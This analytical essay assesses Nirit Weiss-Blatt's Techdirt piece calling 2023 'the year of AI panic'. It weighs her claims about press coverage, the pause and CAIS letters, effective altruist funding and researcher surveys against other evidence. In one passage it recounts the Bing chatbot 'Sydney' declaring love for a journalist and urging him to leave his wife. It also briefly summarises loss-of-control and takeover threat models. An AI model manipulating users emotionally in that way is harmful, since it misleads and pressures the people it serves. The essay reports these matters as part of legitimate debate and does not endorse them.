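# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's "2023: The Year of AI Panic"

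## What does the essay say, and what was it reacting to?

*2023: The Year of AI Panic* is an essay by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt about the fear that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Techdirt, an American blog on technology and policy, published it on 22 December 2023. Weiss-Blatt wanted to explain how that fear had reached front pages and parliaments within about a year of ChatGPT's release. She blamed sensational news coverage, two open letters and a network of organisations funded by effective altruist donors, and she predicted a backlash in 2024. The essay is a little over a thousand words long and draws on ideas she had developed at greater length that spring.

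An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual worry about AI is that companies will build systems more capable than people and fail to control what those systems pursue. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in TIME in April 2023 that if a superintelligence destroyed us, it would probably be because "it turned competent, with goals misaligned with ours". Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) quote the line in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper that reuses parts of the essay. Weiss-Blatt uses the word "doomers" for AI safety advocates, the people who warn of such catastrophes and work to prevent them.

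Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It is best known for recommending cheap, well-tested charities, such as those that distribute malaria nets. Many of its members also believe that reducing even a small chance of human extinction is worth a great deal of money, because so much would be lost. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker financed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is the movement's main funder of work on AI risk.

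Sociologists use "moral panic" to mean public alarm that is out of proportion to a supposed threat and hostile to the people blamed for it. Some writers call it a technopanic when the alarm is about a new technology or medium. Both terms imply that the alarm is excessive, so anyone who uses them has already judged the size of the danger.

### From the techlash to AI

Weiss-Blatt covered social media before she turned to AI. Her book *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* is about the techlash, the turn of press and public against the big technology companies. According to Freethink's profile, she was a research fellow at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School. She writes the newsletter AI Panic and media criticism for Techdirt. In a May 2022 guide, she told technology reporters to distrust both overconfident inventors and overconfident critics.

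On 24 February 2023, Weiss-Blatt wrote on her blog that ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had cheered the industry after years of criticism, but were already facing the old disputes over bias and moderation. She warned AI companies that "Techlash is coming" and advised them to brace themselves.

A week later, on 1 March, Techdirt ran her guide for readers, *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* It uses ten "frames" from a 2022 study by Hannes Cools, Baldwin Van Gorp and Michaël Opgenhaffen. A frame is a stock way of presenting a subject that steers readers towards one view of it. Weiss-Blatt ordered the ten from the most favourable to AI to the most hostile. In "Gate to Heaven" stories, machines bring about a utopia, and in "Helping Hand" stories, AI takes over dull tasks. Frames further down the list cover regulation, ethics and races between companies. "Kasparov Syndrome",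 named after the chess champion who lost to a computer, covers stories in which machines overrule us and take our jobs. The last frame is "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box", in which AI escapes control and threatens humanity's existence. Weiss-Blatt argued that reporters were fitting a new technology into old stories, and that boosters and alarmists helped each other by exaggerating what chatbots could do. She added that the panic had not yet peaked.

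By 14 April her tone was much sharper. *The AI Doomers' Playbook* turned from how journalists write to who supplies them with fears. She offered two explanations. The first was marketing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, kept telling interviewers that AI was frightening, and Weiss-Blatt thought this helped him because investors and recruits are drawn to a product powerful enough to remake the world. The second was what she called panic as a business. Her examples were Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who in her view made their living from the fear itself.

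The piece ends with a checklist for spotting a doomer. A doomer makes up scenarios in which AI kills everyone, offers no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction, wants AI stopped because of its godlike power, believes that only he and a chosen few can stop it, and asks frightened people for their support. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who later became Weiss-Blatt's co-author, added a seventh criterion, that doomers ignore the downsides of their proposals. Weiss-Blatt called someone a doomer only if they met all seven, and wrote that Harris and Yudkowsky did but the AI critic Gary Marcus did not. The definition is loaded because lack of evidence is one of the criteria, so a reader who accepts that somebody is a doomer has already accepted most of her case against them.

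On 26 April Weiss-Blatt criticised in detail a talk called "The AI Dilemma", which Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin had put on YouTube two weeks before. Its title echoed *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media whose leading figure was Harris. She argued that the talk, like the film, portrayed software as a monster with intentions and godlike power over people, and blamed it alone for harms that have many causes. The speakers had coined the name "Gollem-class AIs", after the creature of Jewish folklore that comes to life from inanimate matter. Weiss-Blatt also disputed a survey of AI researchers that they cited three times, and traced the funding of the group that ran it to effective altruist organisations, an approach she used again in the December essay.

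At least two veteran journalists in the audience were also unpersuaded when Harris and Raskin gave the talk live, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*. One of them, Steven Levy of Wired, published an article called "How to Start an AI Panic". Weiss-Blatt went further, calling the alarm over AI a "moral panic" and likening it to the earlier one over social media. She wanted reporters to focus on deepfakes, bias and security flaws. A Reuters Institute article on AI hype describes her work as centered on the objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems people already have.

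### The year as Weiss-Blatt tells it

The essay opens in June 2022 with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told reporters that LaMDA, one of the company's large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text), was sentient. Most journalists doubted him, but Weiss-Blatt thinks the story lingered while OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a million users that August and released ChatGPT in November. The first arguments over these tools were about copyright and cheating at school, and she considers them part of a calmer period before the panic. A year-end story in the Macau Daily Times, however, dated "the first AI panic of 2023" to January, when classrooms reopened and schools began to ban ChatGPT.

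She places the turning point in February, when Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a long and disturbing conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's new Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The next day, the paper ran parts of the exchange on its front page under the headline "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later said that a company would normally fix a bug like this and apologise to the customer, but that this one had become one of the most-read stories in the paper's history.

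After that, Weiss-Blatt writes, coverage "snowballed into a headline competition" and reached its height with TIME's 12 June cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY". A detail in her later Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, supports the commercial part of this story. A Guardian writer had reported that his piece on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as the one on best cases.

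Roose's column is still a weak turning point for the whole account. It was about a chatbot's unsettling behaviour, not human extinction, and headlines about extinction had already appeared. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues themselves cite one from the Daily Star, a British tabloid, dated 26 January, three weeks before his column. The essay's main support for the competition between outlets is a remark by the Center for Data Innovation that a panic turns into "a game of one-upmanship". That is a general observation about panics, which the essay doesn't back with a count of headlines, and it comes from a party to the dispute over regulation. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), the press release for the same report, urged lawmakers to hold off on any new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic had passed.

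The essay then turns to the letters, which asked for very different things. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter gathered nearly 34,000 signatures, according to *High Anx-AI-ety*, a year-end review from DeepLearning.AI. Weiss-Blatt concedes that many signatories did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

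In a one-sentence statement released by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) on 30 May, the signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no measures. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that they kept to twenty-two words because they disagreed about what the threat might look like and how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed. Weiss-Blatt writes that the statement "claimed AI is as risky as pandemics and nuclear war", which is stronger than what they signed, because dangers can be on the same list of priorities without being equally likely or equally bad.

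She then says a flood of doomsday opinion pieces followed, and she quotes four writers. Hendrycks feared that AI would supplant us as the dominant species. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz imagined competing machines using up the Earth's resources until people "starve, boil or freeze". Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Yudkowsky wanted the large computing clusters shut down and was willing to have a rogue data centre bombed.

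Two of these quotations omit important context. In the longer passage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues printed in 2024, Yudkowsky proposes an airstrike to enforce an international agreement against a country that builds a cluster outside it. That is still drastic, and he accepted some risk of nuclear war to get it, but he was describing what states should do under a treaty. Cuenco wanted to ban advanced AI across many industries to protect people's economic security, so he is an odd example of panic about extinction.

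Weiss-Blatt then moves from the opinion pages to politics. Tegmark took part in the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, proposed a global "kill switch" at the House of Lords. He had said he did not expect humanity to survive the century. She sees "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" behind all this, to which effective altruist funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy, had given half a billion dollars since 2014. She stresses that this sum excludes funding for work on nearer problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

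The essay's short ending cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, a former fan of effective altruism, who had called it "cultish" that November and estimated that the same money could have saved 100,000 lives if spent against malaria. Weiss-Blatt also points to reporting on the movement's influence over British and American AI policy. Much of this was already public. In October, Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) had reproduced an account of Open Philanthropy's money at Washington think tanks. Her last heading is "Backlash is coming", but beneath it she says only that the campaign "may backfire" and that she hopes for a reckoning.

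Altman, her main example of panic as marketing in the spring, plays no part in the December essay, and neither does Harris. She now attributes the panic to donors, having earlier attributed it to both companies and campaigners. In the sequel, *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, she lists "The AI Dilemma" and Harris's advocacy among the things the essay had covered, but the Techdirt version mentions neither. She may have been recalling a fuller version from her newsletter, AI Panic, or she may equally have misremembered. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter shows that she has reposted at least one Techdirt piece there.

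### The argument and its support

Weiss-Blatt never sets her case out step by step. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. During 2023 the claim that AI could cause human extinction moved from the fringe into leading newspapers and magazines.
2. It spread because frightening stories attract readers and because the open letters gave the press more of them.
3. The groups behind the letters belong to a wider network that lives largely on effective altruist money.
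4. People from that network gained the ear of lawmakers and asked for extreme controls on AI.
5. The danger they describe is hypothetical, and the money could have done more good elsewhere.
6. Therefore the prominence of extinction fears is the work of a paid campaign, and the public should turn against it.

Weiss-Blatt documents the visible events well. The headlines, letters, opinion pieces and appearances before lawmakers all happened, and she quotes AI safety advocates boasting of their success. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, said that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate".

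Weiss-Blatt infers the causal links in her account. She names no article that a grant paid for and no editor whom a donor swayed. She says the opinion pieces resulted from the public statements around the letters, yet three of the four she quotes appeared before the CAIS statement. By her own account, most of the Future of Life Institute's money came from Elon Musk, so its pause letter doesn't fit well with her argument about effective altruist funders. She also leaves out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, who both said in 2023 that it could lead to human extinction. An explanation based on grants needs to account for people like them. One reader raised Hinton's case in the comments, pointing out that he had left a well-paid job at Google to speak freely.

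Weiss-Blatt assumes that the danger of extinction from AI is small, but the essay contains no argument that it is. It calls the apocalypse "hypothetical", which is true of any catastrophe that has not happened yet. She comes closest to an argument in the April "Playbook", where she complains that the pause letter gave no evidence that advanced language models pose such a risk. Asking for evidence before accepting a moratorium is reasonable, but a weak case for a danger does not show that the danger is low, especially when the machines in question had not been built.

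The gap matters because of the word "panic". "Moral panic" appears only among the tags beneath the article, and the text never defends the term's implication that the reaction was disproportionate. In their 2024 paper, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley define technopanic, following Thierer's earlier work, as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies, and add that the label does not mean the technology is harmless. The reaction to AI in 2023 plainly meets that definition, but so would an intense response to a real danger.

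## Was the coverage of AI extinction risk a moral panic?

Sociologists ask for more than an intense response before they call something a moral panic. Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a book on the mods and rockers, two British youth groups whose seaside scuffles in 1964 the newspapers inflated into a wave of violence. He called the people who take the blame in such episodes "folk devils". In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a test with five criteria:

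- Concern: people worry more than they used to about some group or its conduct, and the worry shows up in polls, news coverage or proposed laws.
- Hostility: they come to see that group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: a substantial part of the public, which need not be a majority, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- Disproportion: the concern is much greater than the danger warrants.
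- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and usually dies down quickly.

Concern rose in 2023 among journalists and politicians. Among the public, it was widespread but mild. In a YouGov poll that Wilson discusses on the Effective Altruism Forum, 17% of people thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction, and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. Yet in a second survey in the same post, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI risks. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* reports that more than half of Americans told Pew in August 2023 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but their concerns could have been about anything from jobs to privacy.

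Hostility is harder to find, because no group in 2023 was quite cast as the villain, as the mods and rockers had been. The AI companies were the obvious candidates, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the CAIS statement themselves. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told two MIT interviewers that the companies "are not actively interested in destroying the world" and blamed competition for the rush. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a Molotov cocktail hit Sam Altman's house in April 2026, and that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. However, one attack three years later is weak evidence of hostility in 2023.

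Experts disagreed about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks it is effectively zero. AI was not near the top of the public's fears either. For Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), pollsters asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. A person could think AI dangerous and still leave it out of a list of three, but a public in a panic about AI would have named it more often.

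The alarm arose suddenly, which fits the criterion of volatility. Whether it then died down depends on the kind of alarm. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project site says technology panics usually fade as people get to know the new tool, see that the alarmists exaggerated and lose interest. British opinion of AI as a whole has instead become more negative. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 48% of adults saw more risks than benefits in October 2023 and 52% did in June 2026. Fear of losing control of AI, which is closer to Weiss-Blatt's subject, may have faded. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation in which that fear fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

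### Out of proportion to what?

"Panic" is a criticism because it implies a disproportionate reaction, and disproportion is the only criterion of a moral panic that requires knowing how large the danger is. Cohen could compare newspaper stories with court records and the actual cost of the damage, but no such records exist for human extinction. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggest some indirect signs, for example that attention to a threat jumps although the threat itself has not changed. This sign is hard to use in support of the essay, because the public saw ChatGPT and then GPT-4 within four months, and people who had thought such systems were decades away had some reason to revise their views. The two sides disagree about how far they should have revised them.

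Weiss-Blatt treats the CAIS statement's call for priority as a claim of equal risk, which makes the alarm look more disproportionate than it was. Priority depends on the size of a loss as well as its probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% is fairly sure it won't happen, but could still consistently sign the statement, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million. A critic can fairly answer that this arithmetic turns any invented probability into an emergency. That is a good objection to the 1% figure, and both sides still need the missing probability estimate.

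Expert opinion in 2026 supplies only part of an answer. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, and thought the forecasts overestimated existing technology. But the 2023 letters were mostly about systems that nobody had built, so the safety of current systems is weak evidence against their warnings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24%. "Dangerous capabilities" got 22%, about the same as disinformation. A question about harm over five years doesn't measure how likely extinction is.

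### What the newspapers printed

Weiss-Blatt writes that concern about existential risk, backed by effective altruists, "took over the AI industry, AI media coverage, and AI regulation" in 2023. Her evidence for the media part is a handful of memorable headlines. Communication researchers would normally test a claim about coverage with a content analysis, in which they draw a sample of articles and sort each one by subject or tone.

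Most of the content analyses found that extinction had a modest place in the coverage. In AI news from 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories of harm, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies were cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, look at how the emphasis on different AI risks varies with an outlet's country and politics, which is a reason to be wary of generalizing about "the media".

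Some evidence supports Weiss-Blatt. The Reuters Institute article on AI hype says early work on British headlines found them swinging between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers", which it describes as closer to her concern. In Freethink, she cites a May 2023 Columbia University study that found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions in the first wave of ChatGPT stories. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that all three newspapers it studied commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, though it also warns against dismissing such coverage as mere hype.

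A ranking of topics also doesn't measure how prominent each story was. One TIME cover about the end of humanity probably affects public debate more than fifty business stories about chatbots. The essay's opening claim that extinction was among the year's "most prominent trends" is reasonably consistent with these studies, but "took over" is not. Weiss-Blatt has since reviewed ten studies of AI coverage in her newsletter and, according to the summary on Reletter, argues that they overlook organised creators and influencers. That is a reasonable complaint about 2026, when AI safety groups were recruiting video makers, but her essay was about newspapers and magazines.

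### What the signers were afraid of

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some signers of the pause letter why they had signed, months before the essay conceded that many signers did not fear extinction. They were students at MIT that spring and emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including professors, executives and retired researchers on five continents.

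Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to alert regulators or give nervous companies an excuse to slow down. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, weapons and people's attachment to chatbots. A few shared the letter's concern about extinction, including James Koppel, a software researcher who worried about it most of all. Everyone who contributed thought AI companies were moving too fast.

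The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that it is biased. They wrote to nearly every early signer at MIT because people there were more likely to reply to an MIT address, and three quarters of the people they approached contributed nothing. Still, 21 conversations are better evidence of the signers' motives than a list of their names.

If Vardi and the others signed the letter because they were worried about fraud and misinformation, then reporters who presented it as a mass warning of doom misdescribed it. That would support Weiss-Blatt's complaint about the press, but it would also make the letter poor evidence for her claim that an ideology of extinction had captured the experts. She still counts it as one of two letters "on 'existential risk'".

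### "Half of AI researchers"

Harris and Raskin told their audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. Weiss-Blatt criticized this statistic in April 2023. It came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The group invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, responded. Only about 150 of those answered the question behind the statistic, and 81 put the chance at 10% or more.

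The famous "half" was 81 people, but the small size of that group is the weakest objection to the figure. If AI Impacts randomly assigned questions to respondents, as survey designers often do to keep a questionnaire short, those 150 people represent all 738. The margin of error on a share near one half is then about eight percentage points either way, which is imprecise but would still support "roughly half of the respondents."

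Non-response is a much more serious problem. The true share among invited researchers would be about 9% if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10%, and about 92% if they would all have answered 10% or above. Neither extreme is plausible, but the gap shows how much the statistic depends on assuming that the 83% who didn't reply think like those who did. Worried researchers may have been keener to reply, or busy ones less keen, and nobody knows the direction of the bias.

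The wording is also a problem, because the question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Permanently losing power would be a disaster, but it isn't the same as everyone dying, and people who quoted the result tended to leave out the second half of the phrase.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). This time each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% when the question was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10% when it was about "human inability to control" advanced AI causing it. Failure to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. The more vivid wording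 seems to have raised respondents' estimates. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

On the "future AI advances" version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. Such estimates can also change easily. In the same paper, the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% after one talk and discussion at Harvard.

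Weiss-Blatt was right that Harris and Raskin should not have presented the figure as a measurement of danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little contact with the basic ideas of AI safety. Being good at building a technology also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects over a century. But she overlooks one merit of the first survey as evidence of what researchers believed. AI Impacts ran it in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, the two letters and the headlines, so the panic of 2023 can't have been what made those 81 people worry.

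### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In her April outline of the case against "The AI Dilemma", Weiss-Blatt listed "distracting people from the real issues" among the talk's faults. Many researchers who work on bias and discrimination made the same complaint that year. People on both sides mostly asserted or denied this causal claim without checking the evidence.

Funding and policy in 2023 give little support to the claim that coverage of extinction risk drew attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside larger dangers. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend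 more than $200 million on present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring's burst of extinction stories. The best evidence for the claim is the British government's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned matters close to existential risk and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness.

Talk of extinction could still have diverted attention from present harms. Interest in all AI topics was growing, and attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can test for this because the researcher decides who sees what. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed different groups headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate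 harms or its benefits, and then asked participants how much various dangers worried them.

The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, disinformation or jobs. Every group worried more about present harms, a finding Neuroscience News put in its title, *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Reading a few headlines in an online survey is weaker exposure than months of news, and legislators have limited time, so the coverage could still distract them. For the public, at least, the experiment is direct evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and no evidence of similar quality supports the claim.

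### A message that fell flat

In 2026 Weiss-Blatt found a study she preferred, by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements. The lab wanted to learn why people who say they worry about AI so rarely act on it. In its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results on an index, where environmental harm scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38 and human extinction scored lowest at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

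An earlier test had a similar result. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children did best. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, has also drawn only small crowds. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

Weiss-Blatt reported the Social Change Lab study under the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, credited her newsletter when he discussed the study in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He wrote that "doomsayers" had pushed the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and "fortunately our community beat it back". He said he could respect a sincere fear of extinction, but objected to organisations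 that poll the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. The funding proposal gives him some grounds for suspicion, since the lab did want messages that work. But campaigners for almost any cause test their messages, and doing so doesn't show that their concerns are false.

Neither of them seems to have noticed that a public that scores extinction last among its reasons to act is hard to describe as being in a panic about it. The study is limited as evidence about 2023, because it took place three years later in one country and measured willingness to act rather than fear. The two can differ, since people often name job losses as their first worry about AI, yet jobs scored only 58. The alarm of 2023 may also have been real but worn off by the time of the study. Still, polls from nearer the time, in which 72% worried little or not at all, suggest that most people had never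 been very frightened.

Weiss-Blatt could make a narrower claim. Goode and Ben-Yehuda distinguish panics that start with the public, panics that the powerful engineer, and panics that interest groups such as campaigners, professional bodies and the press stir up for their own reasons. The interest-group version fits her account of funders, advocates and reporters far better than the idea of a terrified public does. To support it, she would have to show that editors and legislators reacted out of proportion to the danger, even if voters did not, which would still require an estimate of that danger.

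## Is its portrait of AI safety advocates and their money accurate?

"2023: The Year of AI Panic" introduces AI safety advocates through their most frightening sentences and mostly leaves out their reasons. From Dan Hendrycks, it takes only the warning that we may be on "a pathway toward being supplanted". The longer passage, which Weiss-Blatt and colleagues printed in 2024, includes his argument that competition between AI systems may favour selfish ones, as evolution does, and that people have reasons to keep handing power to systems they can't reliably control. He may be wrong, but readers of the essay can't judge that from his conclusion alone. One of them complained in the comments on Techdirt that the site's articles made fun of the doomers "but never even hinted at their arguments".

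The Yudkowsky quotation is worse, because Weiss-Blatt altered it. In TIME, the words about the airstrike end a longer sentence about enforcing an international agreement. She dropped the beginning of that sentence, capitalised the first word of what was left and didn't mark the omission. She also cut his calls for a ceiling on computing power and for "immediate multinational agreements". A reader could easily think he wanted somebody to start bombing data centres at once.

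The full passage is still harsh. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky would have bombed a country that hadn't signed. A later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, defends a similar treaty and admits that it is "an invocation of force", but distinguishes force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided" from violence by individuals. Weiss-Blatt's essay erases that distinction by quoting the airstrike without the treaty. She was still doing this in April 2026, two years after she had printed the whole passage.

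Her phrase "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" suggests that these people work together towards the same end, but they disagreed considerably about what to do. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected the signers of the pause letter but had not signed it because it was "asking for too little to solve it". Hendrycks suggested a multinational laboratory that would buy most of the world's AI chips, and Leahy wanted a cap on the computing power used in training. People who disagree about remedies can still spread the same fear. But Weiss-Blatt shows only that many of them had funders in common, not that anyone coordinated them.

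Her omission of Hinton and Bengio, who shared computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, also makes the worry look more eccentric than it was.

### Half a billion dollars, then 1.6 billion

Weiss-Blatt compiled the essay's figure of half a billion dollars from grants that effective altruist funders publish on their websites and from two public databases, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Besides Open Philanthropy, she names the Survival and Flourishing Fund (backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn), the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Future Fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange. The total averages about $50 million a year since 2014 and seems plausible. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

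A year later, Weiss-Blatt's sequel on Techdirt put the figure at $1.6 billion, an increase of $1.1 billion, though donors had not given that much more in the intervening year. About $665 million of the increase was a single gift that Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, made to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. He gave it in another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu, which the institute converted to dollars with FTX's help. Weiss-Blatt had previously counted the institute at $2.4 million and now counted it at $674 million.

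She also put Open Philanthropy's share at about $780 million, by adding its grants for AI risk to two wider categories, "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". She calls these different names for the same thing, but catastrophic risks include pandemics, so some of that money may have had little to do with AI. Buterin's gift and Open Philanthropy's grants make up about $1.45 billion of the new total, leaving roughly $150 million from everyone else. The total combines a decade of grants with one very large gift, and the institute that received the gift has not necessarily spent it on persuading people.

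Buterin's gift also undermines the essay's claim that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds. That percentage matches a single year, when Musk gave about €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million. Without Buterin's gift, only about $9 million of the $674 million remains, so even if Musk had given all of it, his share would be little more than 1%. Weiss-Blatt calls the gift a "revelation", so she presumably didn't know about it when she wrote the essay, but she reports it in the sequel without correcting her earlier claim. The correction matters because the institute did not depend on Musk when it published the pause letter in 2023.

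The essay also claims that over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money came from Open Philanthropy. A Politico investigation from October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, mentions a $5.2 million grant to the center in late 2022. The grant confirms that Open Philanthropy was a major donor. The percentage may be right, but the grant alone can't establish it, because it would amount to 90% only if the center's total income over the same period was less than about $5.8 million.

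### Malaria nets or AI research

Steven Pinker's estimate that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives implies $5,000 a life, which is reasonable for a good malaria charity. The movement he was criticising, effective altruism, had also paid for a lot of malaria prevention. *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (Scott Alexander, 2023) estimates that the movement had saved about 200,000 lives in its first ten years or so, mostly from malaria. Alexander, a blogger who supports the movement, was generous in crediting it with anything its members had funded or carried out. But Open Philanthropy has given far more to global health and development than to AI.

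Pinker's objection still holds, because the AI money could have saved another 100,000 people. Whether that would have been a better use of the money depends on what the AI grants achieved. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the grants would have needed to lower the chance of extinction by one in 80,000 to save as many lives on average. Nobody can measure so small a change or even be sure of its direction. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for safety work. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off the race that many AI safety advocates now want to slow down.

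### What the money bought

Money can explain why an idea spreads. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Grants also pay salaries, so they help determine which researchers can afford to spend years on a subject and which are in Washington when a senator wants advice.

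Funding ties can't show that an idea is false or that the people who hold it are insincere. A funder who cares about extinction can find people who already share its concern and pay them to work on it full time. Everyone involved can be honest while the debate still shifts towards the funder's interests. That is a serious worry about a field with one dominant donor, and Weiss-Blatt would have had a stronger case if she had argued it. Instead, she uses the funding to suggest that the fear is artificial. The same reasoning would count against her own 2024 paper, whose co-authors include the Abundance Institute's public policy director, but listing the institute's donors wouldn't refute that paper.

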